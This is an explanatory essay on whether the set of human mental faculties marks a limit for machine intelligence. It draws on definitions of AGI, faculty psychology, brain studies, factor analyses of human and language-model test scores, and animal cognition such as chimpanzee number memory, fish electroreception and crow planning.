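# Human mental faculties as an endpoint for machine intelligence

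## What does it mean to call human abilities an endpoint?

People usually compare artificial intelligence (AI) with human intelligence one ability at a time. They ask how well a system remembers, plans or handles abstractions, or whether it has theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The names for these abilities come mostly from the study of human beings. Some writers on AI treat the list of human abilities as an endpoint and think a machine that had all of them would have everything a mind can have. Others think the list records how one species of primate happened to evolve, and see no reason why other minds should be limited to it.

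A bat hunting at night sends out calls, most of them too high for humans to hear, and locates insects from the echoes. A person reading a page turns marks into thoughts about things that may be far away. Bats do not read, but humans did not evolve to read either. In *Let's face it*, Ventura (2014) dates the invention of reading to only 5,000 years ago, too recently for a dedicated brain system to have evolved. Reading therefore has to use older circuits for vision and language.

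So each species seems to have a talent that the other lacks, but humans can learn to echolocate to some extent. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 to get about using clicks and echoes. After 20 sessions over ten weeks, both groups had improved considerably on every measure, and some trainees did about as well as experts. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind experts who had used mouth clicks daily for more than three years, and found that they could detect a 3 cm change in the distance of an object half a metre away. Bats are still better equipped, with calls that reach about eight times the highest pitch a human can hear. But most people who cannot echolocate have never tried, so a list of human abilities based on watching ordinary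 people would leave it out.

A *cognitive faculty* is a named kind of mental ability, such as memory, planning or theory of mind, and the *human repertoire* is the whole set of cognitive faculties that humans have. Reading is better described as a skill that people build from vision, language and memory. Defenders of the human repertoire as an endpoint therefore need to show only that human faculties, with enough training and in the right combination, could produce every skill, not that humans already have every skill.

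### Complete, a ceiling or a yardstick

"Endpoint" can refer to several claims, and writers often switch between them. The completeness claim is that every possible mental ability is a version of a human one. On this view, a machine might remember more or plan further ahead than a human, but it would never have a kind of ability that humans lack. The ceiling claim is that nothing could perform much better than humans do. The yardstick claim, the most modest, is only that human abilities are a useful baseline for measurement, whatever other abilities may exist.

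One of these claims can fail while the others hold. The art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao point out in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that no grandmaster has been able to beat a chess engine in decades. This refutes the ceiling claim, at least for chess. It doesn't affect the completeness claim, because human players also look ahead through possible moves, only less far. Completeness would fail if some creature had a faculty that humans lack, even if it were worse than humans at everything else. The yardstick claim could still hold in both cases, just as physicists can use the Celsius scale, which starts from the freezing point of water, for things much colder and much hotter.

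Researchers who build tests for AI often use human abilities only as a yardstick. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) organise their assessment around ten human faculties, but they expect that AI systems will have cognitive processes that humans lack, and that some human processes may be irrelevant to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise even the use of humans as a yardstick. They call human level a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard", and ask why the standard is not apes, which presumably also have general intelligence.

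Definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) have not always referred to humans. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition, which does not mention humans, requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including ones the system's makers did not anticipate. AGI now usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* specifies a well-educated adult as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Goertzel's practical explanation that researchers prefer the human level because it is a concrete target and makes evaluation easier.

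Intelligence beyond the human level is usually called *superintelligence*. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both writers reject the idea that human performance is an upper limit, but neither definition covers whether the set of human abilities is complete. A machine that did everything humans do a thousand times better, and nothing else, would satisfy both.

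### What "arbitrary" can mean

Critics of using human abilities as a standard often call it arbitrary, which could mean three things. They may mean that human faculties are historically contingent, so that a different run of evolution would have produced different ones. They may mean that human faculties are not optimal and a better set was possible. Or they may mean that the human set has no special standing among all the sets of faculties that minds could have.

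Contingency and poor design often go together. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) gives the example of the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify just 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The spare words could have specified more amino acids and so allowed more kinds of protein. But evolution cannot reassign one now, because in any complex organism the change would wreck almost everything that depends on the code. Biologists also credit the redundancy with softening the effect of mutations, so how wasteful the code looks depends on what one wants from it. Yudkowsky thinks evolution left similar marks on human thought.

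A trait can also fit one sense of "endpoint" without fitting the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, digital hardware has components ten million times faster than neurons. The speed of neurons is therefore far from optimal, but it isn't much of an accident, since any animal made of living cells would probably run into a similar limit, wherever it evolved. Echolocation serves both bats and toothed whales very well, and they evolved it separately, which suggests more than luck. Yet it has no special standing among possible minds, and nobody proposes using it as a standard for rating other animals.

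Critics who show that human faculties arose by accident have not shown that anything lies beyond them. Suppose that human thought is universal, in the sense that a person with unlimited time and paper could follow any line of reasoning. Primates might have acquired that capacity through a string of accidents, but a machine still could not follow any reasoning that such a person couldn't, though it might be faster.

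### Differences of degree, means and kind

When a machine outperforms people at something, it helps to classify the case by asking whether an unaided human could do the same after a lifetime of practice, and whether any human faculty describes well how the machine does it.

A *difference of degree* means that the machine has more of a faculty humans already have. The ability isn't new, even if no human could match it. For example, a phone keeps every number its owner has saved, while the owner may know five by heart. The phone's ability would still be memory if it held ten million numbers, more than anyone could memorize in a lifetime.

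With a *difference of means*, the machine does a task humans can do, but by a process humans do not use. The chess program on the same phone is the standard example. Klowden and Tao describe engines that beat masters by mechanically exploring game trees, the branching sequences of moves and replies, whereas a strong player examines a few lines and relies on a feel for the position. One could reasonably object that the engine is also just looking further ahead, which would make this a difference of degree. The classification depends on how finely one describes the process, and a looser description makes the machine seem more human. The framework from Burnell and colleagues deliberately leaves this question aside, since it measures what a system accomplishes, not how. Yudkowsky cautions that relaxing the constraints on how a machine may achieve intelligence does not mean lowering the standard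 for the result.

A machine's ability shows a *difference of kind* only when no unaided human could match it with a lifetime of practice and no human faculty describes well how it works. The difference between humans and dogs is an everyday example. A dog can see a newspaper, but no training will enable it to learn from the page what happened in parliament yesterday, and describing reading as a great deal more of what dogs do doesn't explain it. Bostrom used the gap between humans and other animals to make a similar point about machines.

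Finding a case where humans are in the dog's position is harder. Sonar doesn't qualify, because people can learn to use it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention the detection of electrical fields in water, which some fish can do but humans can't learn because they lack the receptors. Whether any human faculty describes this ability well is open to dispute. A defender of completeness would call it perception through an unfamiliar channel, and it easily fits Burnell and colleagues' definition of perception as the ability to extract and process sensory information from the environment. But a faculty defined that broadly can cover almost any new ability. A good description should at least help someone predict what the system can do and where it will fail.

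Humans may also be able to understand an ability that differs in kind from their own. Biologists can explain what electric fish do without being able to do it themselves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates incomprehensibility from the looser senses in which AI is called alien. A system may have superhuman capabilities, goals at odds with human ones, or ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once someone states them. None of these requires a concept that humans cannot form. The paper raises the stronger possibility that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. It gives a formal argument that there is room for such distinctions, and treats whether trained models contain any as an open empirical question.

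### From a map of minds to a practical question

The question in its modern form goes back to "The structure of the space of possible minds", a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham. Sloman wanted researchers to study "many discontinuities, or divisions within the space of possible systems" (quoted in Ball, 2022, *The Book of Minds*) rather than keep looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, summarises the proposed work as a survey of what different minds can do, followed by a study of which computational mechanisms explain it. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, interprets the space of possible minds to include animals, extraterrestrials, every way of building AI, and minds that could have evolved but never did. Sloman told Ball that the field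 had largely ignored the 1984 paper, but Ball found several leading AI researchers who disagreed.

The size of the space of possible minds does not show that the human repertoire is incomplete, because minds can differ without having different faculties. Assuming that minds are programs, Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many by repeatedly copying a mind and adding one to its favourite number, but none of the copies can do anything the original could not.

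Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, summarized the critics' position in 2002 by describing humans as "a noncentral special case" among minds in general. He conceded in the same passage that a theory of minds in general was not yet possible, since "two points are not enough to draw a curve" and science had only one. Bostrom's book then described three forms that superintelligence might take. Two differ from human intelligence in degree. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, and a collective superintelligence gets its power from many smaller intellects working together. The third comes closest to a difference of kind. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, perhaps with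 cognitive talents that no human has ever had. Bostrom also thought that any of the three could eventually build the others, so the distinction matters less in the long run than at the start.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) continue Sloman's mapping in *Cognition spaces*. They place cells, brains, robots and human–AI pairs in spaces with axes such as computational complexity, and find clusters with large empty regions between them. They attribute these gaps to evolutionary accident, physical constraint and the limits of present design. The cause matters because engineers might fill a gap that evolution left by accident but could never fill one that physics forbids. The maps cannot yet distinguish the two, because the researchers chose the axes and positioned the systems only relative to one another.

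For most of these decades there was little to test these ideas on. That changed in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems passed one test after another that people had devised with humans in mind. Klowden and Tao judge that language models have effectively passed the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and that the test has lost its standing as a result, much as chess did. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that language models can also beat the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this amounts to human-level AGI.

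Success on this scale makes comparison with humans less informative. Once a system outscores every person who took a test, its rank is the same whether it has a little more of a human faculty or is doing something no human does. Evaluators now have to decide what else to look for. For the first time, they also have something like Yudkowsky's second point, although today's models learned largely from human writing and so are not independent of the first. Evaluators can also look inside a model, and Pierucci and colleagues propose to locate a representation there, alter it and measure how the model's behaviour changes, before anyone can say what the representation means.

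## Where does the list of human faculties come from?

Philosophers were listing the powers of the mind long before anyone could measure them. Aristotle distinguished powers of nutrition, perception and thought. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published a book on the intellectual powers, with separate essays on the senses, memory, conception, abstraction, judgement, reasoning and taste. Historians call this approach *faculty psychology*, because it explains what people do by saying they have a faculty for it. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall assigned 27 faculties, including pride, love of offspring and a talent for poetry, to separate organs in the brain. He thought the shape of the skull showed how large each organ was.

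An old objection is that naming a faculty explains nothing. John Locke pointed out in the 17th century that saying the body has a digestive faculty doesn't explain how digestion works. The Harvard psychologist William James raised a similar objection at the start of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asked why a God-given faculty of memory should keep yesterday's events better than last year's, and told psychologists to study the conditions under which people remember. But he still gave chapters to attention, conception, memory, imagination, reasoning, instinct and will. According to *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, the book remained a standard text for over 30 years.

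The chapter headings have changed less than the science. *Refocusing neuroscience* (Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis, 2022) lists the headings of a modern textbook: perception, attention, memory, learning and development, language, motor control, executive functions and consciousness. Instinct and will are gone, and executive functions, which include planning and self-control, are new. Some names are much newer than James. "Theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. "Working memory", which people now use to judge computers, came partly from computing: it appeared in a 1960 book that modelled human planning on computer programs.

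Other cultures have divided the mind differently. *Naming the Mind* (Danziger, 1997) begins with Danziger's two years teaching psychology at an Indonesian university. A colleague there already taught a course called *ilmu djiwa*, roughly the science of the soul. Danziger suggested joint seminars on motivation and learning, but the colleague thought each topic lumped together things with nothing interesting in common. Danziger concluded that the categories of 20th-century American psychology do not reflect a natural and universal order. These categories also carry social expectations. In the West, Danziger writes, everyone is supposed to have private motives and social attitudes, and to fall somewhere in the distribution of intelligence.

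This argument works better for "intelligence" and "attitude", which acquired their technical meanings fairly recently, than for memory, on which Aristotle wrote a separate treatise. A cultural history also doesn't make a category wrong. People had a word for gold long before chemistry, and it turned out to refer to a single element, while "fish" used to include whales. Researchers need evidence from brains and behaviour to find out whether "memory" is more like "gold" or the old use of "fish".

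### Looking for the words in the brain

Neuroscientists often take a word such as "attention" or "emotion" and look for the brain activity that goes with it. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, an essay dating from 2001, Buzsáki (2020) objects that this assumes philosophers had already divided the mind correctly. His best example is theta, a rhythm in the hippocampus, deep in the brain. Endre Grastyán, working with cats, linked theta to orienting towards something new, while Cornelius Vanderwolf, working with rats, linked it to voluntary movement. Researchers had therefore tied the same rhythm to both perception and action, which psychologists usually treat as opposites. Buzsáki also points out that anatomists distinguish only 52 areas of the human cortex, far too few to give every psychological term its own.

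Buzsáki wants researchers to start with recorded brain activity and build a new vocabulary from it. A published reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, opposes giving the brain priority over the study of mind and behaviour. The theta example gives the reply some support, since both laboratories had to observe their animals' behaviour before they could propose a function for the rhythm.

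This is part of a wider debate about *cognitive ontology*, the question of which mental categories are real and how they relate to the brain. Broca's area is known for its role in language, so researchers who see it active may conclude that a person is using language. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack tested this common inference using a database of brain-imaging experiments. He calculated that if the chance of language use was 50% beforehand, activity in Broca's area raised it only to about 69%, because many other tasks activate the area too. In response, he helped build a public catalogue of mental terms and the tasks that measure them, so that researchers could revise the terms as evidence came in.

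Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed in 2010 that such overlap is normal. In his theory of *neural reuse*, evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses instead of building a new circuit for each ability. Anderson pooled more than a thousand imaging experiments from eleven domains, such as language, memory and emotion, and found that a typical large region of cortex was active in about nine of the domains. Pessoa and colleagues go further and call the standard mental terms "epistemically sterile". They trace the separation of emotion from cognition partly to Victorian ideas of hierarchy, in which a civilised cortex restrained the primitive brain beneath it. The amygdala, often known as a fear centre, connects with every major division of the cortex and its related structures, and Pessoa and colleagues think it takes part in emotion, cognition and action.

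The old categories could still be valid even though they share brain regions. Remembering, for example, might depend on a particular pattern of interaction between regions that each have other functions too.

The best evidence for some of the divisions comes from patients. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a short string of digits in mind. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days without remembering having done it before. A patient known as K.F. had almost the reverse problem, and could repeat back only about two digits but learned new material normally over longer periods.

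Pairs like this matter because a patient who has lost only one of two abilities might have lost the harder one. In 1996 Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found opposite deficits in two groups of patients within one experiment, in which they were trained to predict the weather from sets of cards. Patients with amnesia got better at predicting but remembered little about the training, while patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but did not get better. If one kind of learning were just harder than the other, both groups should have failed at the same one.

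These cases are good evidence that the human brain has several memory systems that can fail separately. They are weaker evidence that memory is a single faculty, because the real divisions are within what we call memory. They also do not show that a machine would need the same divisions.

### Finding faculties in test scores

Psychologists who study intelligence instead gave many people many tests and looked at which scores were correlated. Their main tool is *factor analysis*, which summarises a large table of correlations with a few underlying quantities called factors.

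Suppose that a thousand people take four tests. Two are verbal (vocabulary and reading) and two are spatial (picturing a shape after it turns, and picturing a sheet of paper after someone folds it). A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests line up perfectly, and 0 means that one score is no guide to the other. The results, made up for the example, look like this:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Folding |
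|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.61 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Folding | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1 |

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, so scores on different tests are positively correlated. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and explained it by a single general factor, *g*.

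Factor analysis assumes that each score is a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the standard formula, x = Lf + e, where x is a person's list of scores, f is that person's standing on each factor, and e is what the factors don't explain. L holds the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it.

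A general factor with a loading of 0.6 on every test therefore predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between any two. This matches the correlation between each verbal test and each spatial one. But vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.61, which is 0.25 higher than predicted. A verbal factor with a loading of 0.5 on each of them accounts for the difference (0.5 × 0.5), and a spatial factor does the same for the two spatial tests. Together, the three factors reproduce the table exactly. Real data never fit this exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors.

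Other explanations fit the same table equally well. There might be no general ability, only a verbal and a spatial ability that correlate at 0.59. Even the general pattern of 0.36 does not require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. If each test used a random 36 of 100 independent processes, any two tests would share about 13 and correlate at about 0.36.

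Psychologists built the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll* (CHC) model by applying this kind of analysis on a much larger scale. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. John Horn added more broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the factors in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Later researchers merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's. Ilić and Gignac count about 16 broad abilities in a recent version and name seven as the most widely studied: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed, and reading and writing. *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten domains from CHC.

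Planning and theory of mind are not among those seven. Their absence doesn't mean they are unimportant, since factor analysis can only group the tests that someone chose to give. Within that limit, the results are fairly stable. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which general factors (g) from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and notes that g strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

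### Differences between people are not parts of a mind

A factor describes how people differ from one another, not how any one of them works. Someone who measured a thousand cars would find that engine size, weight, top speed and fuel use mostly rise together, and could summarise them with one factor, but that factor would not be a part inside any car. Brakes might not show up in the analysis if all the cars had equally good ones. Similarly, an ability that all adults had to the same degree would produce no factor, however much their thinking depended on it.

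Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly. The first is well established, but psychologists still disagree about the second. This matters for the claim that the human repertoire is complete, because CHC, probably the best-supported list of human abilities, describes how people vary on the tests psychologists have given them. It was never meant to list the mechanisms of human thought, let alone those another mind might have.

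### The same analysis on language models

Researchers can treat AI language models as the test-takers and *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI, as the tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first to do this, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Together, these accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Language modelling means predicting the next word of ordinary text, a task that human intelligence tests do not include. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling.

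Ilić and Gignac tested whether the human structure carries over to language models. They took 591 language models and 12 tests, and assigned the tests to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain-specific knowledge, and reading and writing. The four-ability model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. The data instead fit a model with one general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. Part of the problem was that HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense that they had classed as fluid reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with a mathematical test from its own group. The way they grouped the tests may partly explain the failure, since nobody designed these benchmarks to measure CHC abilities.

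Later studies used newer models and a wider range of benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, both found a single factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a related method and found that two dimensions were enough to predict missing scores.

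| Study | Year | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | One general factor and one smaller one |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 2025 | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 39 | 14 | One dominant factor, weaker among newer models |
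| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 2026 | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions |
| Zhu | 2026 | 421 configurations | 12 | One factor |

Zhu points out that the number of factors depends partly on the stopping rule. Zhu's rule kept one factor, but several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one did. Missing scores also limited Krakauer's main analysis to 19 models and five benchmarks, for which one factor explained 90% of the variance. In a smaller comparison on four benchmarks, that share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained for long reasoning arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models.

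The dominant factor is not necessarily a machine version of g. If a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen as one group, older children would do better at nearly everything, and much of the general factor would reflect age. Similarly, Kearns argues that the dominant factor in language models often stands in for model size, and Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in it. Date isn't the whole explanation, since Krakauer's factor still explained 77% of the variance even with the trend over time removed.

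*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Besides a general component in the scores, Epoch AI found a weak second one that mostly distinguished Claude models, which were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI attributes this pattern to the priorities of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

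The same score can also reflect different weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, the newest from late 2025, a test of spatial working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen the empty ones. Eleven human volunteers did well, and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models always had the full record, yet several of them still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures.

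## Do human faculties reflect the accidents of human evolution?

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that most of the mind is the same in everyone and so does not show up in differences between test scores. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an eye needed five genes and that each occurred independently in 20% of the population. Only one person in 3,125 would have all five. A complicated organ can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has nearly all of its parts, and the same should hold for complicated mental machinery. Explaining this shared design requires asking how the species came to have it.

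People who think it is an accident of history usually argue along these lines:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helped ancestors survive and reproduce where they lived, which is not the same as thinking well in general.
2. It works through small changes to existing parts, and each change has to be useful straight away, or at least do little harm.
3. A human brain also has to fit through a birth canal, run on the energy a primate can get from food, and make do with slow neurons.
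4. Human faculties are therefore the ones that happened to pay off and happened to be within reach. They are probably not the best possible, and probably not a complete set.
5. Minds with another history could have better faculties, or different ones.

Yudkowsky writes that "evolution never refactors its code." Refactoring means reorganising a working program to make it easier to extend. A programmer can rewrite a hundred files at once, even if the program would crash with only half of them done. Evolution is limited to small changes, so if two mutations help together but each does harm alone, neither is likely to last long enough to combine with the other.

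Human thought may reflect accidents of evolution. Yudkowsky suggests that people reason with the help of their senses, such as by picturing things, partly because the circuits for vision and hearing already existed and used energy even when they weren't needed. A designer might have built a separate system for reasoning. Deliberate reasoning came last, and the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it. In 2002 Yudkowsky put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years. Fossils from Morocco have since extended that to about 300,000, which is still a short time for a complicated organ to evolve.

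The physical limits are easier to measure. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligence, calls human-level ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" left by evolutionary constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull a primate can give birth to. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a person who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by running enormous numbers of cells at once, and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Anthropologists disagree about whether the birth canal sets the limit on skull size, and some think babies are born when they are because the mother's metabolism cannot support a larger one.

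Bostrom goes further and suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled the role because they got there first. If our ancestors became cleverer gradually, the first species able to start such a civilisation would have done so before it became much cleverer than necessary. This assumes that a lack of intelligence delayed civilisation. But modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so the delay may have had more to do with climate, population or accumulated knowledge, and humans may have been well above the minimum intelligence needed.

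People can also easily mistake a useful feature for an accident. Humans have a brain region that responds strongly to faces, and Yudkowsky cites evidence from brain injuries that it also helps people become experts at telling other similar things apart. A designer who removed it as a quirk of a sociable primate might lose a general ability. Yudkowsky concedes that biologists who assume a feature has a purpose usually turn out to be right.

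Even with these reservations, the argument makes a good case that human faculties are contingent, but it does not show that other minds could have better or different ones. Some apparent flaws may be side effects of something useful, and a mind without them might be worse in other ways. To show that other faculties are possible, critics need an example of one that humans lack. Animals are the obvious place to look, since they have different evolutionary histories.

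### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The best-known candidate is Ayumu, a chimpanzee born in 2000 at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa describes the test he and Sana Inoue used in a 2007 paper. Five different numerals from 1 to 9 appeared in random places on a touch screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals.

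At 210 milliseconds there is no time to look at each numeral in turn. Ayumu still got about 79% of trials right, while nine human adults did far worse. Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge* puts their scores, and those of Ayumu's mother, Ai, between 20% and 40%. Newspapers and scientists widely repeated the conclusion that young chimpanzees have better working memory than people.

The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions and the humans had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people matched Ayumu after practice (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*). Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students to beat Ayumu, according to *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024), which corrects a 2012 blog post that had repeated the original claim.

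The result is less clear with more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan had about 170 people play the task as an online game. With five numerals, 66 of the better players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, although the game always used consecutive numbers starting from 1, which makes it easier. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%, and the best managed 18%. Matsuzawa maintains that no human, even after a great deal of practice, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy in an easier version where nine numerals stay visible until the first touch. But half the online players completed 24 trials or fewer. A fair test would need people who had practised from early childhood, as Ayumu did.

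Matsuzawa also suggested that the meanings of the numerals slow people down. To test this, Roberts and Quillinan replaced the numerals with arrows, colours and made-up symbols. People got about 10% fewer of these right, whereas Matsuzawa's explanation predicts that they would get more right. The replacements may just have been less familiar than numerals.

The rest of the evidence on chimpanzees does not point to an exceptional working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed many experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, compared with a traditional figure of seven for human adults, and perform roughly like children of four or five. If so, Ayumu must do the number task in some other way, perhaps by briefly keeping an image of the screen. Matsuzawa recalls that a noise once distracted Ayumu for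 about ten seconds before he touched all five squares in the right order, which suggests that any such image does not fade quickly.

Ayumu's ability differs from people's at most in degree. People can also remember where nine numerals were, but they usually need ten to twenty seconds to learn the positions.

### Birds, fish and octopuses

Birds that store food have a practical use for remembering places. Chickadees and titmice hide nearly every item in a different spot and can remember the spots for at least four to six weeks, according to *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* (Smulders, Douglas and colleagues, 2023). Scrub jays also keep track of time. *Why might animals remember?* describes an experiment in which Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide wax worms, which they like best but which rot, and peanuts,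 which keep. The jays went back for the worms when the worms were still fresh, but looked for the peanuts after a longer wait.

Researchers have also found that each time a chickadee hides a seed, a few neurons in its hippocampus fire in a combination specific to that cache, called a barcode. Nearly the same combination returns when the bird retrieves the seed. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, point out that it seems to return only once retrieval has begun. The bird may therefore recognise a hiding place on arrival without being able to recall it beforehand. People can both recognise and recall places, and some have memorised tens of thousands of digits of pi. A person who trained for a lifetime could very likely learn as many hiding places as a chickadee.

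The electric sense of some fish is a stronger candidate, because humans cannot learn it. The elephantnose fish of African rivers produces weak electric pulses with an organ near its tail, and receptors in its skin measure the field around its body. An object that conducts better than water increases the current through the nearest patch of skin, and a poor conductor reduces it. This lets the fish find insect larvae in mud at night.

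Yudkowsky argues that a sense includes the machinery for interpreting what it detects, which suggests that the fish has more than an extra channel of information. Human vision, for example, turns light into a scene of solid objects many times a second, a calculation nobody could do by deliberate thought. He imagines a mind with a sense for computer code that could see what human programmers have to work out slowly. A missing sense can therefore limit thinking as well as perception.

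The octopus shows how differently a nervous system can be arranged. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, it has about 500 million neurons, a number more typical of animals such as dogs, and three-fifths of them are in its arms. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the arms, the brain and the lobes that handle vision, whereas a single human optic nerve has about a million. The brain selects and starts an action, and the arms' own nerves control the detailed movements. An octopus finds much of its food by reaching into crevices it cannot see into, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that the nerves outside the brain can coordinate some of this searching without the brain.

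But people can also feel around in a hole for something, so the difference is in how it is done. That difference is only partial, since the human spinal cord handles part of walking.

### What crows and apes have in common

Crows do many of the things that apes do, although their last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago. One would not expect such distant relatives to have evolved the same faculties as humans if those faculties were merely accidents. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that the three groups often perform about equally well in tests of cognition. Various species of crow and parrot make or use tools, and some plan ahead.

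In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues showed crows an apparatus containing food. Five minutes later the crows could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that they got access to the apparatus. Boeckle and colleagues concluded that the crows chose tools with that event in mind, but acknowledged that researchers still disagree about whether any animal plans for specific events.

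Crows can nest one pair of symbols inside another, like brackets within brackets. Some linguists had thought this ability was unique to humans, who use it to put one clause inside another. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, crows arranged unfamiliar lists this way about 40% of the time, roughly as often as children of three or four. Macaques, which are much more closely related to humans than crows are, needed extra training.

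Crows manage this without a layered cortex like a mammal's. Cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from those of vertebrates over 550 million years ago, have no hippocampus. But *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that they can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. In the experiments, the same signal meant different things in different places, so a cuttlefish had to remember where it had learned each meaning.

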